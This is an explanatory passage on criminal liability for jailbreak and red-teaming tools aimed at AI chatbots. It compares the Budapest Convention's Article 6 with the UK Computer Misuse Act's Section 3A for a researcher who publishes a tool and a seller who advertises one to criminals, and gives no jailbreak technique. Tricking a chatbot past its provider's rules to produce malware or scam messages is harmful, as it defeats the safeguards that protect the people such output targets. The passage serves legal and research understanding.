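The main international rule is Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime that more than 70 countries have joined. It requires them to criminalise making, selling or distributing a program designed or adapted primarily for certain computer crimes, such as breaking into a system or damaging data, if the person doing so intends someone to use it for such a crime. The article expressly excludes tools for authorised testing or protection of computer systems. Countries can opt out of much of it.

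Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act is broader because it covers any "article", including a program or data, whatever its main purpose. A person commits an offence by making or supplying one intending that someone will use it to commit or assist a computer misuse offence. Supplying one, or offering to, is also an offence if the person believes that such use is likely. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

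These laws may not cover jailbreaking a model. Someone who uses their own account to trick a chatbot into answering has broken the provider's rules, but it is unclear whether that counts as unauthorised access to a computer. The laws apply more clearly when the user wants the answer for a later crime, such as malware for breaking into a company's network.

| Legal test | Researcher who publishes a tool for red teaming | Seller who advertises the tool to criminals |
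|---|---|---|
| Article 6: the tool is primarily for computer crime | Probably not | Arguable, especially if the seller has not altered it |
| Article 6: the person intends a computer crime | No | Yes, if the advertisement promotes hacking |
| Section 3A: the person intends a computer misuse offence | No | Yes, on the same evidence |
| Section 3A: the person believes such an offence is likely | Depends on what the researcher expected | Almost certainly |

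In the UK, the researcher's main legal risk comes from the test of whether they believed criminals would probably misuse the tool. Acknowledging in a paper that misuse is possible is different from believing it is likely, but a prosecutor might use a strongly worded ethics statement as evidence of that belief. Under Crown Prosecution Service guidance, prosecutors should consider what a program does and how much thought the supplier gave to who would use it. The guidance contrasts sending the program to a vetted list of security professionals with posting it openly. Vetted release therefore reduces the researcher's legal risk as well as the risk of misuse.

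The seller might have a defence under Article 6 if the program is an unmodified red-teaming toolkit, because its primary purpose would still be testing. Section 3A does not allow that defence. An advertisement promising help with break-ins is strong evidence of the seller's intent, and offering the program is enough for an offence even if nobody buys it. A seller whose product is fake may not intend or expect any hacking, but is probably defrauding customers.

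Neither law covers every harmful use of a jailbreak. A tool sold to write scam messages would fall under the UK's Fraud Act, which makes supplying articles for fraud a separate offence with a maximum sentence of ten years. Writing political propaganda is not a crime under either law. Enforcement also depends on reaching the seller, who may be in a country such as Russia that has never joined the Budapest Convention.
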